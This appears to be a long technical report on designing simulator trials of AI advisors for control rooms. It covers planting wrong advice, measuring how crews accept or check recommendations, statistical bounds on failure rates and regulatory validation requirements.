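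People who volunteer to test an AI may like the idea of it more than their colleagues do. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two later experiments in which people's general trust in automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and judged automated procedures. A trial with enthusiasts could therefore give a misleading picture of how often operators would accept the AI's advice, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

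Drawing shifts by lot from the roster would avoid most of this, and it could be done through regular simulator training. The Korean researchers collected 165 records from digital control rooms over three years during training that the crews had to do anyway. The crews would need a promise that the results won't affect their licences, or they may behave as if they were taking an exam.

### How much practice crews need

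None of these studies establishes how long people need to practise with an advisor before their behaviour settles. Operators had about two hours of training on Rancor, a far simpler system than a control room, and participants in the formaldehyde study had less than an hour. All the controllers in the FAA's trial said they needed more training. The students improved over 30 sessions, which suggests that a morning's introduction is too short, although they were learning a whole control panel, not just an advisor.

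Instead of fixing the number of practice hours, a developer could continue practice until performance levels off, for instance until three runs in a row bring no improvement in how quickly the crew deals with advice. Crews in the comparison group need the same amount of simulator time without the advisor, or the benefits of practice will look like benefits of the advisor. The practice runs should also include some of the advisor's typical mistakes, so that the crew doesn't learn that checking its advice is pointless.

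Hughes and colleagues recommend excluding the minority of students who can't reach an adequate standard in training. That is reasonable in an experiment on workload, but a deployment trial should include operators who fall short of the standard, because they will be on shift when the advisor is deployed.

### From the simulator to the plant

Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, cite a study of simulated anaesthesia in which the anaesthetists expected trouble in at least 64% of the scenarios and paid too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70%. Operators may also follow procedures more strictly because someone is watching, or look for the particular accident they expect. But they may also take more risks because nobody can get hurt.

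Most of these effects probably make over-reliance on an AI advisor look less common than it would be in service. A crew that knows it is testing an AI will look for the AI's mistakes. If crews accept dangerous advice even then, that is strong evidence against deployment, while a good result is weaker evidence in favour.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving participants ordinary work. In the anaesthesia study, participants supervised a junior colleague. For control rooms, Shirley and Smidts suggest a routine maintenance procedure. Shirley and Smidts also surveyed 30 student operators on how real the simulator felt and which accidents they had expected. They warn that the results don't represent experienced operators, but the method would suit a trial with licensed crews. Experimenters could ask each crew how likely they had thought wrong advice was, to find out whether the wrong-advice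 scenarios surprised them.

Few studies directly compare operators' performance in simulators with their performance in real events. After Three Mile Island, the NRC planned to review operating experience for data on operators' responses and to measure their error rates in controlled experiments. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, from the early 1980s, compares how long operators took to begin the first correct manual action in real and simulated abnormal events. The aim was to calibrate simulator results so that researchers could apply them to plants with more confidence, but the comparisons were preliminary and the field data had limitations. Even a close match would show only that simulators reproduce operators' speed in control rooms without AI. There seems to be no tested way to predict a crew's success rate in service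 from its success rate with an AI advisor in a simulator.

Habit is the hardest part to simulate. An AI advisor that is right 99% of the time makes about 100 recommendations for each mistake, but a two-day trial may have room for only 20. The trial therefore can't reproduce the months of good advice that might lead operators to stop checking recommendations carefully.

After six months of limited use, the same crews could return to the simulator for another test, with new scenarios that include one with wrong advice. Crews that have practised with the advisor but never used it at work would run the same scenarios for comparison. If the first group accepts wrong advice much more often, habit has weakened their checking, and the developer can learn this before a real fault occurs.

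## Choosing scenarios in which the advice is right, wrong or missing

Suppose eight crews each receive 20 recommendations from an advisor that is right 99% of the time. If the experimenters don't plant mistakes, the trial will contain fewer than two wrong recommendations on average, with a 20% chance of none. The trial can measure a, the acceptance rate for right advice, but provides almost no evidence about b, the acceptance rate for wrong advice. A crew that approves everything unread would do as well as one that checks every recommendation against the gauges, and perhaps better, because checking takes time.

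Experimenters therefore have to include wrong advice on purpose, and their choice of errors strongly affects the result. b will look low if the errors are absurd and high if nobody could detect them.

### Nurses and students with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses with AI predictions of varying quality (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants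 also saw a predicted probability of an emergency, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100% because it is apparently measured as the gap in concern between emergency patients and the rest. In a hypothetical example, participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others. A 60% improvement would widen the gap from 3 points to 4.8. A 120% decline would change it to −0.6, meaning that participants were slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

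The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own. In the formula for a crew's success rate, w was high for these cases, so most of the damage came from b. Annotations did not significantly change the effect of the predictions. Ohio State News reports that performance collapsed even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction, shown as a solid red bar. This is better evidence against relying on explanations than the Imperial College sepsis experiment, where the explanations gave little or no sign of the error.

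About 97% of the participants were students, and all of them read charts without being able to examine a patient or consult a colleague. Twelve nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people from misleading predictions. The size of the loss therefore does not reliably predict how a licensed crew would perform.

Morey and colleagues' study is most useful as a model for choosing scenarios. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI output across increasingly difficult cases. It reports the results separately because an average would hide the failures. Calculated from the midpoints of the two ranges, the average gain would still be about 52% for an advisor that gave the most accurate predictions 95% of the time and the most misleading ones the other 5%.

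Trials that classify all advice as safe or unsafe leave out mediocre advice. In the leak example, the advisor might name the right circuit but the wrong line, or rate two causes as equally likely. Crews may see such advice more often than plainly wrong advice, and it could help them start looking in the right place or waste the limited time they have.

Morey and colleagues warn developers against just patching each failure a test uncovers. If crews follow a wrong diagnosis of one valve, retraining the model on that valve removes the error from the next trial but leaves the crews no better at catching the next mistake. They admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests, although most of their projects have needed only 20 to 30 participants. They overstate their case in calling tests of people and AI together the only reliable way to predict real-world effects,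 because a simulator result may not carry over to service, but tests of the model alone are clearly worse.

### Advice that disappears

An advisor can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared this with wrong advice in a process-control simulation. One group worked without an aid. The others first had several trials with an aid that was always right. It made their diagnoses faster and more accurate, and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis.

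Participants were slower and less accurate, and had a higher workload, both when the aid disappeared and when it was wrong. Accuracy fell somewhat when the aid disappeared and much further when it was wrong, probably because a wrong diagnosis, unlike a missing one, gives people no reason to keep looking.

A trial still needs scenarios with missing advice, since a design that does well when advice is wrong may do badly when it is missing. In the space-capsule experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that students had difficulty returning to manual work only after using the most automated version of the aid, but their tendency to follow wrong advice didn't depend on the version.

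Advice can also be missing in two ways. The advisor's screen can go blank in the middle of a leak, which everyone can see is a failure, or the advisor can fail to detect the leak, which leaves the screen looking the same as on a normal day. In the second case, a crew that has come to rely on early warnings may notice the leak later than a crew that never had an advisor. An outage scenario can't reveal this delay, so the trial should include both kinds of failure.

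### A classification of automation failures

*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) presents a four-category classification that Skraaning and Jamieson published in 2023, after their dispute over the stuck valve at Halden. The examples used here to illustrate the categories involve an AI advisor and are invented.

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Elementary failure: the automation's own software, hardware or power supply fails | All the readings are correct, but a programming error makes the advisor name the wrong pipe |
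| Systemic failure: the automation works as designed but gets bad data, conflicts with other systems or operates outside its limits | A faulty flow sensor leads the advisor to blame a healthy pipe |
| Breakdown in interaction: the design makes the automation hard to understand or use properly | The screen doesn't show that the advisor has stopped using a sensor, so the crew overestimates the evidence for its diagnosis |
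| Human or organisational slip: people misunderstand the automation, lack training or coordinate badly | A substitute operator assumes that the advisor monitors the whole plant, but it covers only one circuit |

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known systemic failures. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was near a stall. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports that designers and test pilots had expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist. But the same sensor also distorted the captain's speed and altitude readings and set off other warnings, so the pilots were already busy with several apparent problems by the time MCAS acted.

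If scenario designers feed a false sensor reading only to the advisor, the crew can check against correct gauges, which it might not have in the plant. The false reading should reach every display, alarm and controller that uses that sensor.

Van Paassen and colleagues object that the classification sorts failures by their visible symptoms, and they propose a complementary scheme based on how people and automation interact. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the categories overlap and may direct blame at the wrong people. If an operator doesn't understand the advisor, for instance, the cause could be poor training or a confusing interface. Chiou would rather allow several labels for each failure. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thinks human factors specialists should concentrate on what the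 interface shows the crew, including whether the data are valid and whether the automation is near its limits.

These objections matter a lot for an accident investigation but much less for a trial, where the classification serves mainly as a checklist. A developer who has 15 scenarios with software errors and none with a bad sensor can see that sensor faults are missing, whatever the categories are called. Chiou also thinks such a list could help with testing.

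In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke objects to treating human slips as separate from the system and wants researchers to study how whole teams respond. In one experiment Cooke describes, teams of three took photographs with a simulated drone. When part of a display failed, team members worked around it by giving each other the missing information. In other runs, a confederate working with the researchers took one of the three roles, posed as an autonomous system and misunderstood requests. The two real participants kept repeating the request or gave up on the photograph. Some assumed they were at fault because they thought the AI should know the task better than they did.

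The participants were new to the task, and licensed operators would probably be more confident. But the result suggests that an estimate of b from a trial of a display can't be used for an advisory agent. The agent's trial needs its own wrong-advice scenarios, including some in which the agent misunderstands a question.

### Building the set of scenarios

The wrong advice in scenarios is best taken from errors the advisor has already made. Tests on stored data and a silent trial will produce a list of these errors, with the readings that led to them. Researchers who invent errors may make them too obvious, as the extreme sepsis doses probably were, or choose ones the advisor would never make.

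People who know the plant but won't take part in the trial can then rate how much harm each error would do if the crew acted on it, and how easily a crew could notice it. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, recommend a similar method for aviation, in which focus groups of experts and future users list possible failures and rate how critical they are.

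The raters can judge how noticeable an error is by looking for the reading that contradicts it, which may be next to the recommendation, on a panel across the room, or nowhere. They should also consider how soon the consequences would show. A review of failure-detection research by MITRE, a US research organisation, cites an early finding that people quickly detected control failures that produced large errors, and concludes that salience is critical.

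For the leak, the sorted errors might look like this:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious | The advisor recommends cutting the water supply while the level gauge is visibly falling | The advisor names a healthy pipe, and the panel shows the same false flow reading |
| Minor | The advisor recommends closing a valve that the screen already shows as closed | The advisor names the right pipe but slightly underestimates the leak |

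The experimenters should draw errors at random from each group, so that the developer can't pick the most harmless ones. Most should be serious errors that are hard to notice, because these could do the most damage. Obvious errors are also useful, since a crew that follows one has probably stopped checking the advice. This selection differs from the mix of errors in service, so the experimenters must weight the results by how often each kind occurs there.

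If no available reading contradicts wrong advice, even a perfect crew might accept it. The scenario then tests recovery, such as how long the crew takes to realise that the water level is still falling after they have isolated the pipe the advice identified.

Past errors don't cover every possible failure, so the set also needs bad sensor data and situations outside the training data. A sensor can stick at its last value, drift slowly or jump about. NASA guidance on software testing adds values outside the permitted range, events in an unexpected order, and network or memory problems. A network delay could leave the advisor diagnosing the plant as it was five minutes ago. Another scenario is based on Skraaning's warning that automation can hide a fault. An automatic controller replaces the water lost through the leak, so the level stays steady, and both the crew and the advisor may miss the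 leak until the controller reaches its limit.

To find situations outside the training data, the developer needs a list of possible plant conditions compiled independently of that data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts machine learning, where developers usually assume that the data already exist, with safety engineering, where engineers first specify what data to collect. The list might include low power, a pump out for maintenance, and two simultaneous faults. Any combination missing from the training data is a candidate scenario. The advisor may still give the right advice in such a case, so the experimenters have to run the case beforehand and record the advisor's recommendation.

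Each fault should be given to some crews with right advice, to others with wrong advice, and to others with no advisor. If wrong advice came only with the hardest faults, a poor result might reflect the difficulty of those faults rather than the advice. The crews without an advisor also provide an estimate of w, their unaided success rate on the cases the advisor gets wrong.

If the AI is a conversational agent, a scripted error may fail as soon as the supervisor asks a follow-up question. Experimenters could instead recreate the readings and questions that previously led the agent to make errors, and let it answer freely. It won't make the same mistake every time, so they would need spare runs and a full log of its answers to each crew.

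### The first failure and how often advice should be wrong

People usually respond worst the first time automation fails, because they don't expect it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes this first-failure effect in a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience. They worked through several blocks of traffic with an aid that always resolved conflicts correctly. Then the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent the aircraft towards a third one. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure, but a display showing the aircraft's altitudes in profile removed much of the drop in performance. This result supports showing operators the raw data behind the advice, and the trial could produce it only because it included a failure.

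Data on how operators respond to a first failure are also scarce. Newman and Foyle (2003), in *Test Scenarios for Rare Events*, point out that most failure-detection experiments get only one valid observation from each pilot. In one simulator study they cite, pilots found another aircraft on the runway in two of 19 landing approaches, and they reacted faster the second time.

Later failures still provide some evidence. In another study that Newman and Foyle describe, 12 pilots each faced 16 unexpected events, such as a frozen speed reading or an aircraft on the runway. The pilots must soon have expected trouble, yet they missed 36% of the events with a head-up display and 26% with ordinary instruments. If crews keep accepting wrong advice after they know it is coming, b is probably at least as high in service as in the trial.

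Foyle and Hooey recommend making 80% to 90% of the scenarios normal, so that participants use the system as they usually would instead of looking for faults. They mention two alerting systems whose designers put an alert in all or about 90% of the test runs to avoid wasting simulator time. Under their rule, an advisor that makes 20 recommendations in a trial could give two to four wrong ones. That is far more than an advisor with 99% accuracy would give, but a much lower rate would leave too little to measure, and a much higher one would amount to testing a different product. Wickens estimates that automation starts to help at roughly 75% reliability, so if a third of the advice is wrong, crews may reasonably stop using it.

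The first wrong recommendation should come after a long run of good advice, and the researchers should analyse it separately from the rest. They can vary which kind of error comes first among crews. With 12 crews and the four groups in the table, three crews would get their first failure from each group.

The most disruptive scenario should come last. Foyle and Hooey gave captains a wrong taxi route on a display that their first officers couldn't see, while the map both could see showed the right one. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. An argument like that, or a sudden loss of trust in the system, could have affected every later run.

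### What crews know beforehand and the debriefing

Crews should know that the advisor can be wrong, because they would know it in service. Telling them it can't be wrong would make their acceptance rate as uninformative as the Swedish controllers' 95%. But they shouldn't know how many errors the trial contains or when the errors will occur.

Researchers have sometimes used a cover story. In a flight experiment that Newman and Foyle describe, pilots believed the researchers were measuring their navigational accuracy. The safety pilot then secretly shut off the vacuum system that drove two of their instruments, and the pilots later said the failure surprised them. In a trial of an AI advisor, it is probably enough to tell crews truthfully that the trial measures workload and teamwork as well as plant performance, and that the researchers will explain some details afterwards. An outright lie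 could make the plant's staff less willing to take part in the next trial.

Training also affects the result. Manzey and colleagues report that people checked an aid's diagnoses more carefully if they had seen it fail during training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. The trial crews should therefore see the same number and kinds of errors in training as future users will. If the developer gives them a special course on the advisor's mistakes, the trial will underestimate b for everyone who doesn't get that course.

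The debriefing should start with open questions, such as what surprised the crew and when anyone first doubted the advice. If the interviewer first reveals which recommendation was wrong, people may sincerely but wrongly remember having been suspicious. The researchers can question each member separately before the crew talks together, which may reveal doubts that someone didn't voice. They should compare the answers with the simulator log, given how many pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that never existed.

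Detailed questions about the advice after each run would reveal the trial's purpose, so the experimenters must save them until after the last run. They should then explain every planted error, so that nobody returns to work believing a false diagnosis or distrusting the advisor because of a mistake it would rarely make. Crews at the same plant talk to each other, though, and one crew could reveal the first failure to the next shift. The experimenters can ask crews to keep the details to themselves, but giving each crew a different selection of errors is safer.

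## Choosing the measures and the number of crews

A simulator run produces hundreds of numbers, and a developer who chooses among them afterwards can nearly always find some that favour the advisor. The team running the trial should therefore rank the measures beforehand. Crew outcome comes first, followed by acceptance of right and wrong advice. Next come situation awareness, workload and communication, which help to explain those results, and then ratings of trust and satisfaction.

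### Measuring the outcome

The trial has to establish whether the plant exceeded a safety limit, how long the crew took to reach a safe state, and whether anyone did something harmful, such as isolating a healthy pipe. In the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu and colleagues used the simulator's log to rank consequences for the methanol tank from 1 (the plant is safe) to 5 (the tank implodes), with air in the tank and then a shutdown in between. Most of the ranks correspond to a pressure limit, so nobody has to judge how well the operator did.

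Their "overall performance" rating is less useful. In the two tank scenarios, "optimal" meant being among the fastest quarter of participants to recover, and "poor" meant being slower than the median, so half the participants would have been rated poor even if all of them had saved the plant easily. The researchers also defined accuracy as the squared distance from the correct setting, so when they replaced six missing accuracy scores with zeros, they counted them as perfect. A trial that decides on deployment needs fixed performance limits and a written rule for missing data.

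The ranking of outcomes depends on the plant. A shutdown is nearly the worst result on the formaldehyde scale, but a nuclear crew that trips the reactor early has made it safe, though the plant loses electricity output. Experimenters should count unnecessary trips separately from exceeded limits. They also need a rule for crews that never reach a safe state, because these crews have no response time to record. If the analysis leaves them out, an advisor that makes slow crews fail could appear to speed up the response.

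### Measuring acceptance

If the advisor doesn't improve the outcome, the acceptance rates may show why. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a null result can mean the tool gives useful advice in an unhelpful way.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or both from what people did. Twenty used a multi-step procedure, usually asking for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. This gives a clear measure, but it isn't practical during a leak because a supervisor can't stop to write down a diagnosis. Also, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so they offer little guidance on measuring reliance in licensed crews.

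In a control room, acceptance is easiest to define by actions. A crew accepts advice if it starts the recommended action within a set time, whether or not anyone presses "accept". The log should also show which readings the crew opened before acting, whether it followed only part of the advice, and whether it later reversed the action. For example, if a crew follows wrong advice to close a valve and reopens it 20 seconds later, the log should show both the acceptance and the recovery.

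### Measuring awareness, workload and communication

Four tools are common in simulator trials.

| Tool | How it works | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | The simulator stops without warning, the screens go blank, and people answer questions about the plant's state, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers compare the answers with the correct ones. | Changes between the stops |
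| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | The simulation continues while someone asks one question at a time. Researchers record the speed and accuracy of each answer. | Awareness at the busiest moments, when operators can postpone the question |
| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | People rate their own awareness after the run. | Anything they don't know they missed |
| NASA-TLX (NASA Task Load Index) | People rate six aspects of workload during or after the run. | When workload peaked, if they rate it only once |

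*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current option. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM's rate was 64%. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART, in which people rate their own awareness, and either SAGAT or SPAM, probably because those ratings partly reflect how confident people feel.

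These percentages come from reviews by Endsley, who created SAGAT, according to Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement*. They also depend on the expected differences being real. SAGAT still seems the best choice, because it checks what people know against the facts. Halden objects that stopping the simulator disrupts the crew, so experimenters could use SAGAT only in extra runs that don't count towards the outcome. If they question each crew member separately, they can also find out whether the supervisor and the reactor operator have different diagnoses.

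Good situation awareness doesn't guarantee good performance. A meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers by Bakdash and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two, so awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. An advisor that improves SAGAT scores therefore still has to improve the outcome, or at least not harm it.

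For workload, NASA-TLX asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the original version, people also compare the six aspects in 15 pairs and choose the one that contributes more to workload. The number of times they choose an aspect is its weight:

workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose an operator rates mental demand at 80 out of 100, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, performance at 40, frustration at 50 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 66, while the simpler version, a plain average, gives about 52. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reports that studies comparing the two have variously found the simpler version more, less or equally sensitive. Either will do, but the team has to choose before the trial.

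Hart, who helped develop the NASA-TLX, says there is no useful "redline" above which workload is too high. So a trial can show that workload rose from 52 to 66, but not that 66 is dangerous. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, add that equal steps on such scales don't represent equal increases in workload, and that different measures of workload often disagree. People may also rate a task as more demanding because they failed at it, so a high score after a bad run may be a result of the failure instead of its cause. The separate ratings are probably more useful than the total. For example, if only time pressure rises when crews use the advisor, its messages may be too long.

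To measure communication, researchers can record who first questions the advice aloud, how long after the first contradictory reading they do so, and whether the rest of the crew responds. Counting these events is easier than grading them. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that observers' ratings of awareness seem less reliable than their ratings of other teamwork skills.

### Why trust ratings should not decide the gate

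The gate tests what crews do, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much, or may trust one because it agrees with them. A supervisor with 30 seconds left might follow a wrong diagnosis despite doubting it, and the crew would close the wrong valve even though a questionnaire would show low trust.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with simulated recommendations. They rated wrong recommendations as less helpful than right ones, but these ratings didn't show that the wrong recommendations had made their choices worse than they were with no recommendation.

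A developer could also raise trust ratings with a more confident tone or a more attractive screen, without improving the advice. The ratings are still worth collecting, since operators who dislike an advisor may switch it off, and their complaints can help the developer find a design fault. But the average rating, high or low, shouldn't override the trial's results.

### The same crews with and without the advisor

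In a crossover trial, such as the ethylene study, every crew works both with and without the advisor, so differences in skill between crews matter less. If crews' results under the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial with eight crews is as precise as a trial that divides 32 crews into two groups.

Half the crews should start with the advisor and half without it, so that practice and fatigue don't favour either condition. Each crew also needs a different fault in each condition, or it will remember the answer. The experimenters could use two equally large leaks in different lines. Half the crews would get the first leak with the advisor and the second without it, and the rest would get the reverse. Combining the two orders with the two ways of assigning the leaks gives four groups, so eight crews would put two in each.

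*Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) describes a study at Halden with a similar design. Twenty-five licensed operators, working individually, answered questions about plant readings using different displays, with the order of the displays balanced between crews. Each operator got 30 questions per display, drawn at random from a list of 50, so two draws shared 18 questions on average. That overlap matters little if the readings have changed, but an operator who had already diagnosed a leak would have a large advantage if the same leak came up again.

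### When crews change with every case

A crew's tenth recommendation may affect it differently from its first. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people dealt with this problem. They define four effects, each of which compares outcomes at the same point in a series of cases:

| Effect | Comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Global | Having had the advisor throughout, against never having had it |
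| Immediate | Having it for the first time, against never having had it |
| Habituation | Having had it throughout, against having it for the first time |
| Skilling | Having just lost it after using it throughout, against never having had it |

The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Suppose a new advisor raises a crew's success rate by 10 percentage points, but with repeated use the crew checks the advice less and the rate falls by 6 points. The global effect is then 4 points. The gate should be based on the global effect once crews are used to the advisor, calculated separately for right and wrong advice.

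Some trials randomly switch the advice on or off for each case, as the Copenhagen trial did with emergency calls. If half the cases come with advice, people get only half the exposure they would get in service. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it. If full exposure raises agreement by 20 points and the algorithm is right 90% of the time, then by their formula a long trial of this kind would underestimate the average benefit by 8 points. It would also underestimate acceptance of wrong advice by 10 points, which is the more dangerous error.

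In a crossover trial, crews that start with the advisor may do worse than usual when they lose it, which makes the advisor look better than it is. If their scores without it are 10 points lower than usual, the trial overstates the advisor's benefit by 5 points, because only half the crews had it first. Balancing the order doesn't remove this error.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. In their simulation of growing agreement, with the same 20-point effect, this design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case switching. A control-room trial is unlikely to have that many crews.

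However, a two-day crossover trial already includes two of the four groups needed for the smallest possible version: one that gains the advisor on the second day and one that loses it. Adding eight crews to the original eight, four that always have the advisor and four that never do, would allow a rough estimate of all four effects on the second day. But one day of habituation is much less than six months. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, which excludes most advisory agents.

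### What 24 clean runs can prove

Suppose crews complete 24 runs with wrong advice, and none of them ends in a serious failure, such as an exceeded safety limit. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it is f and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 12% for 24 runs. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 runs without a serious failure.

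Runs by the same crew aren't independent, because a supervisor who trusts the advisor in one run will probably trust it in the next. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per crew and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same crew. If eight crews do three runs each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.6. The 24 runs then count as 15 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 18%. The correction is approximate when there are no failures, and a fuller model in which crews differ in their failure rates gives about 16%.

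Extra runs by the same crews add little information, far less than runs by additional crews. By the same correction, eight crews would have to do 20 runs each, 160 in all, to provide as much information as 24 independent runs. The team can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures, so it has to take the value from earlier trials or show the result for several values.

In published results, researchers often treat repeated decisions by the same person as independent. In the Imperial College sepsis simulation, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 cases (46%) after seeing the AI's advice. Festor and colleagues report a 95% interval of 40% to 52%, about what the standard formula gives for 228 independent decisions. But 38 doctors made six decisions each. If the correlation between decisions by the same doctor were 0.3, the interval would widen to roughly 36% to 56%.

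### How much worse is acceptable

A non-significant difference in accuracy doesn't establish equivalence or harm, but Fernandes and colleagues draw both conclusions. In a study of 12 operators, they describe accuracy with different displays as "statistically equivalent" without stating how large a difference would have mattered. In their second study, they interpret one of the non-significant differences in accuracy as harm to performance.

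A non-inferiority test requires the team to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance. In an invented version of the leak, the reactor trips after 300 seconds, and even slow crews without the advisor stop the leak within 260. The team decides that an average delay of up to 30 seconds is acceptable. Crews are on average 5 seconds slower with the advisor, and the difference has a standard deviation of 40 seconds across crews. With 12 crews, the 95% upper bound on the average delay is about 26 seconds, so the advisor passes. With eight crews and the same average and spread, the bound is about 32 seconds, so the advisor fails.

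The team has to base the margin on the plant's safety limits, not on the number of crews available. An average can hide one crew that took two minutes longer, so the team should also count trips and exceeded limits.

Comparing success rates requires far more data than comparing times. Suppose crews succeed in 90% of runs, the acceptable loss is 5 percentage points, and the advisor makes no difference. A simple comparison then needs about 445 independent runs with the advisor and 445 without to have an 80% chance of passing. That is a good reason to measure how close crews came to a limit as well as whether they exceeded it.

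### Combining results for right and wrong advice

To correct for the planted errors, the experimenters can weight the results by e, the advisor's real error rate:

net gain = (1 − e) × gain with right advice − e × loss with wrong advice

Suppose right advice raises crews' success from 90% to 96%, while wrong advice lowers it from 80% to 50%. If the experimenters make 20% of the advice wrong, the advisor lowers average success in the trial by 1.2 points. At a real error rate of 1%, it would raise average success by 5.6 points. The advisor does more good than harm until its error rate reaches about 17%. But if a failure after wrong advice is ten times as bad as one that right advice prevents, this limit drops to about 2%.

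Because this average can hide a disastrous response to wrong advice, the team also needs a separate limit on serious failures. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and at most 18% of those lead to a serious failure, at most 0.18% of all recommendations do, or about two in every 1,000. That rate might be tolerable for a tool that plans maintenance, but hardly for one that advises on reactor faults.

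The error rate is uncertain too. If a silent trial finds 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the 95% upper bound on e is about 1.7%, and the cautious estimate rises to three serious failures per 1,000. An advisor may also be wrong much more often during an emergency, so the team should use a separate error rate for emergency scenarios if it can estimate one.

### What small trials can still do

Eight crews are enough to find common design faults. If a confusing screen would mislead 30% of crews, there is a 94% chance that it will mislead at least one of the eight. For a fault that affects 5% of crews, the chance is only 34%. A small trial can also show large, consistent effects. If the advisor made no difference to speed, there would be less than a 1% chance that all eight crews would reach a safe state faster with it.

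A small trial can also justify stopping a deployment much more easily than going ahead with it. If three of eight crews follow the same dangerous recommendation, the true rate is very likely at least 11%. That may be reason enough to redesign the advisor, whereas eight crews without a failure would leave a lot of doubt.

Bayesian analysis combines a trial's results with earlier evidence, expressed as a prior distribution. Without earlier evidence, it helps very little. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, 15 clean runs give an upper bound of 17%. If crews had two serious failures in 60 independent runs with an earlier version of the advisor, and the team gives those runs half weight because the software has changed, the bound falls to about 10%. The half weight is a judgement, and a developer has an interest in setting it high. Outside reviewers should agree on the prior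 before the trial and check how the bound changes under a more sceptical one.

Pooling trials across plants would provide stronger evidence. If 20 plants tested the same version of an advisor with eight crews each, and every crew did three wrong-advice runs, the 480 runs would count as 300 independent ones. With no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate would be 1%. But crews at the same plant share instructors and habits, so the number of independent runs would be somewhat lower. A good average could also hide one plant where the advisor works badly.

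## Validation with users that regulators already require

Regulators already expect tests with users before some control rooms, cockpits and medical devices enter service. How binding that requirement is depends on its source. A law binds everyone it covers. Guidance describes what a regulator's staff will accept, and an applicant can propose another method but has to defend it. A voluntary standard binds a developer only if a regulator or a customer adopts it. In late 2026, most detailed instructions for tests with crews were in guidance, most of which was older than the AI advisors it might now have to cover.

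### What US nuclear law leaves to guidance

The NRC finalised Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, in 2026. Its section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR) requires plant designs to reflect state-of-the-art human factors engineering wherever people support safety or emergency functions. Applicants must also set out which safety functions belong to people and which to automation. The section doesn't prescribe a test with crews.

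Integrated system validation is the nuclear industry's test of the finished control room, with crews, on a simulator. It is part of one of the 12 elements of NUREG-0711, the guide that NRC staff use to review human factors work. In its Standard Review Plan, the NRC (2016) expects an operating licence application to address all 12 elements.

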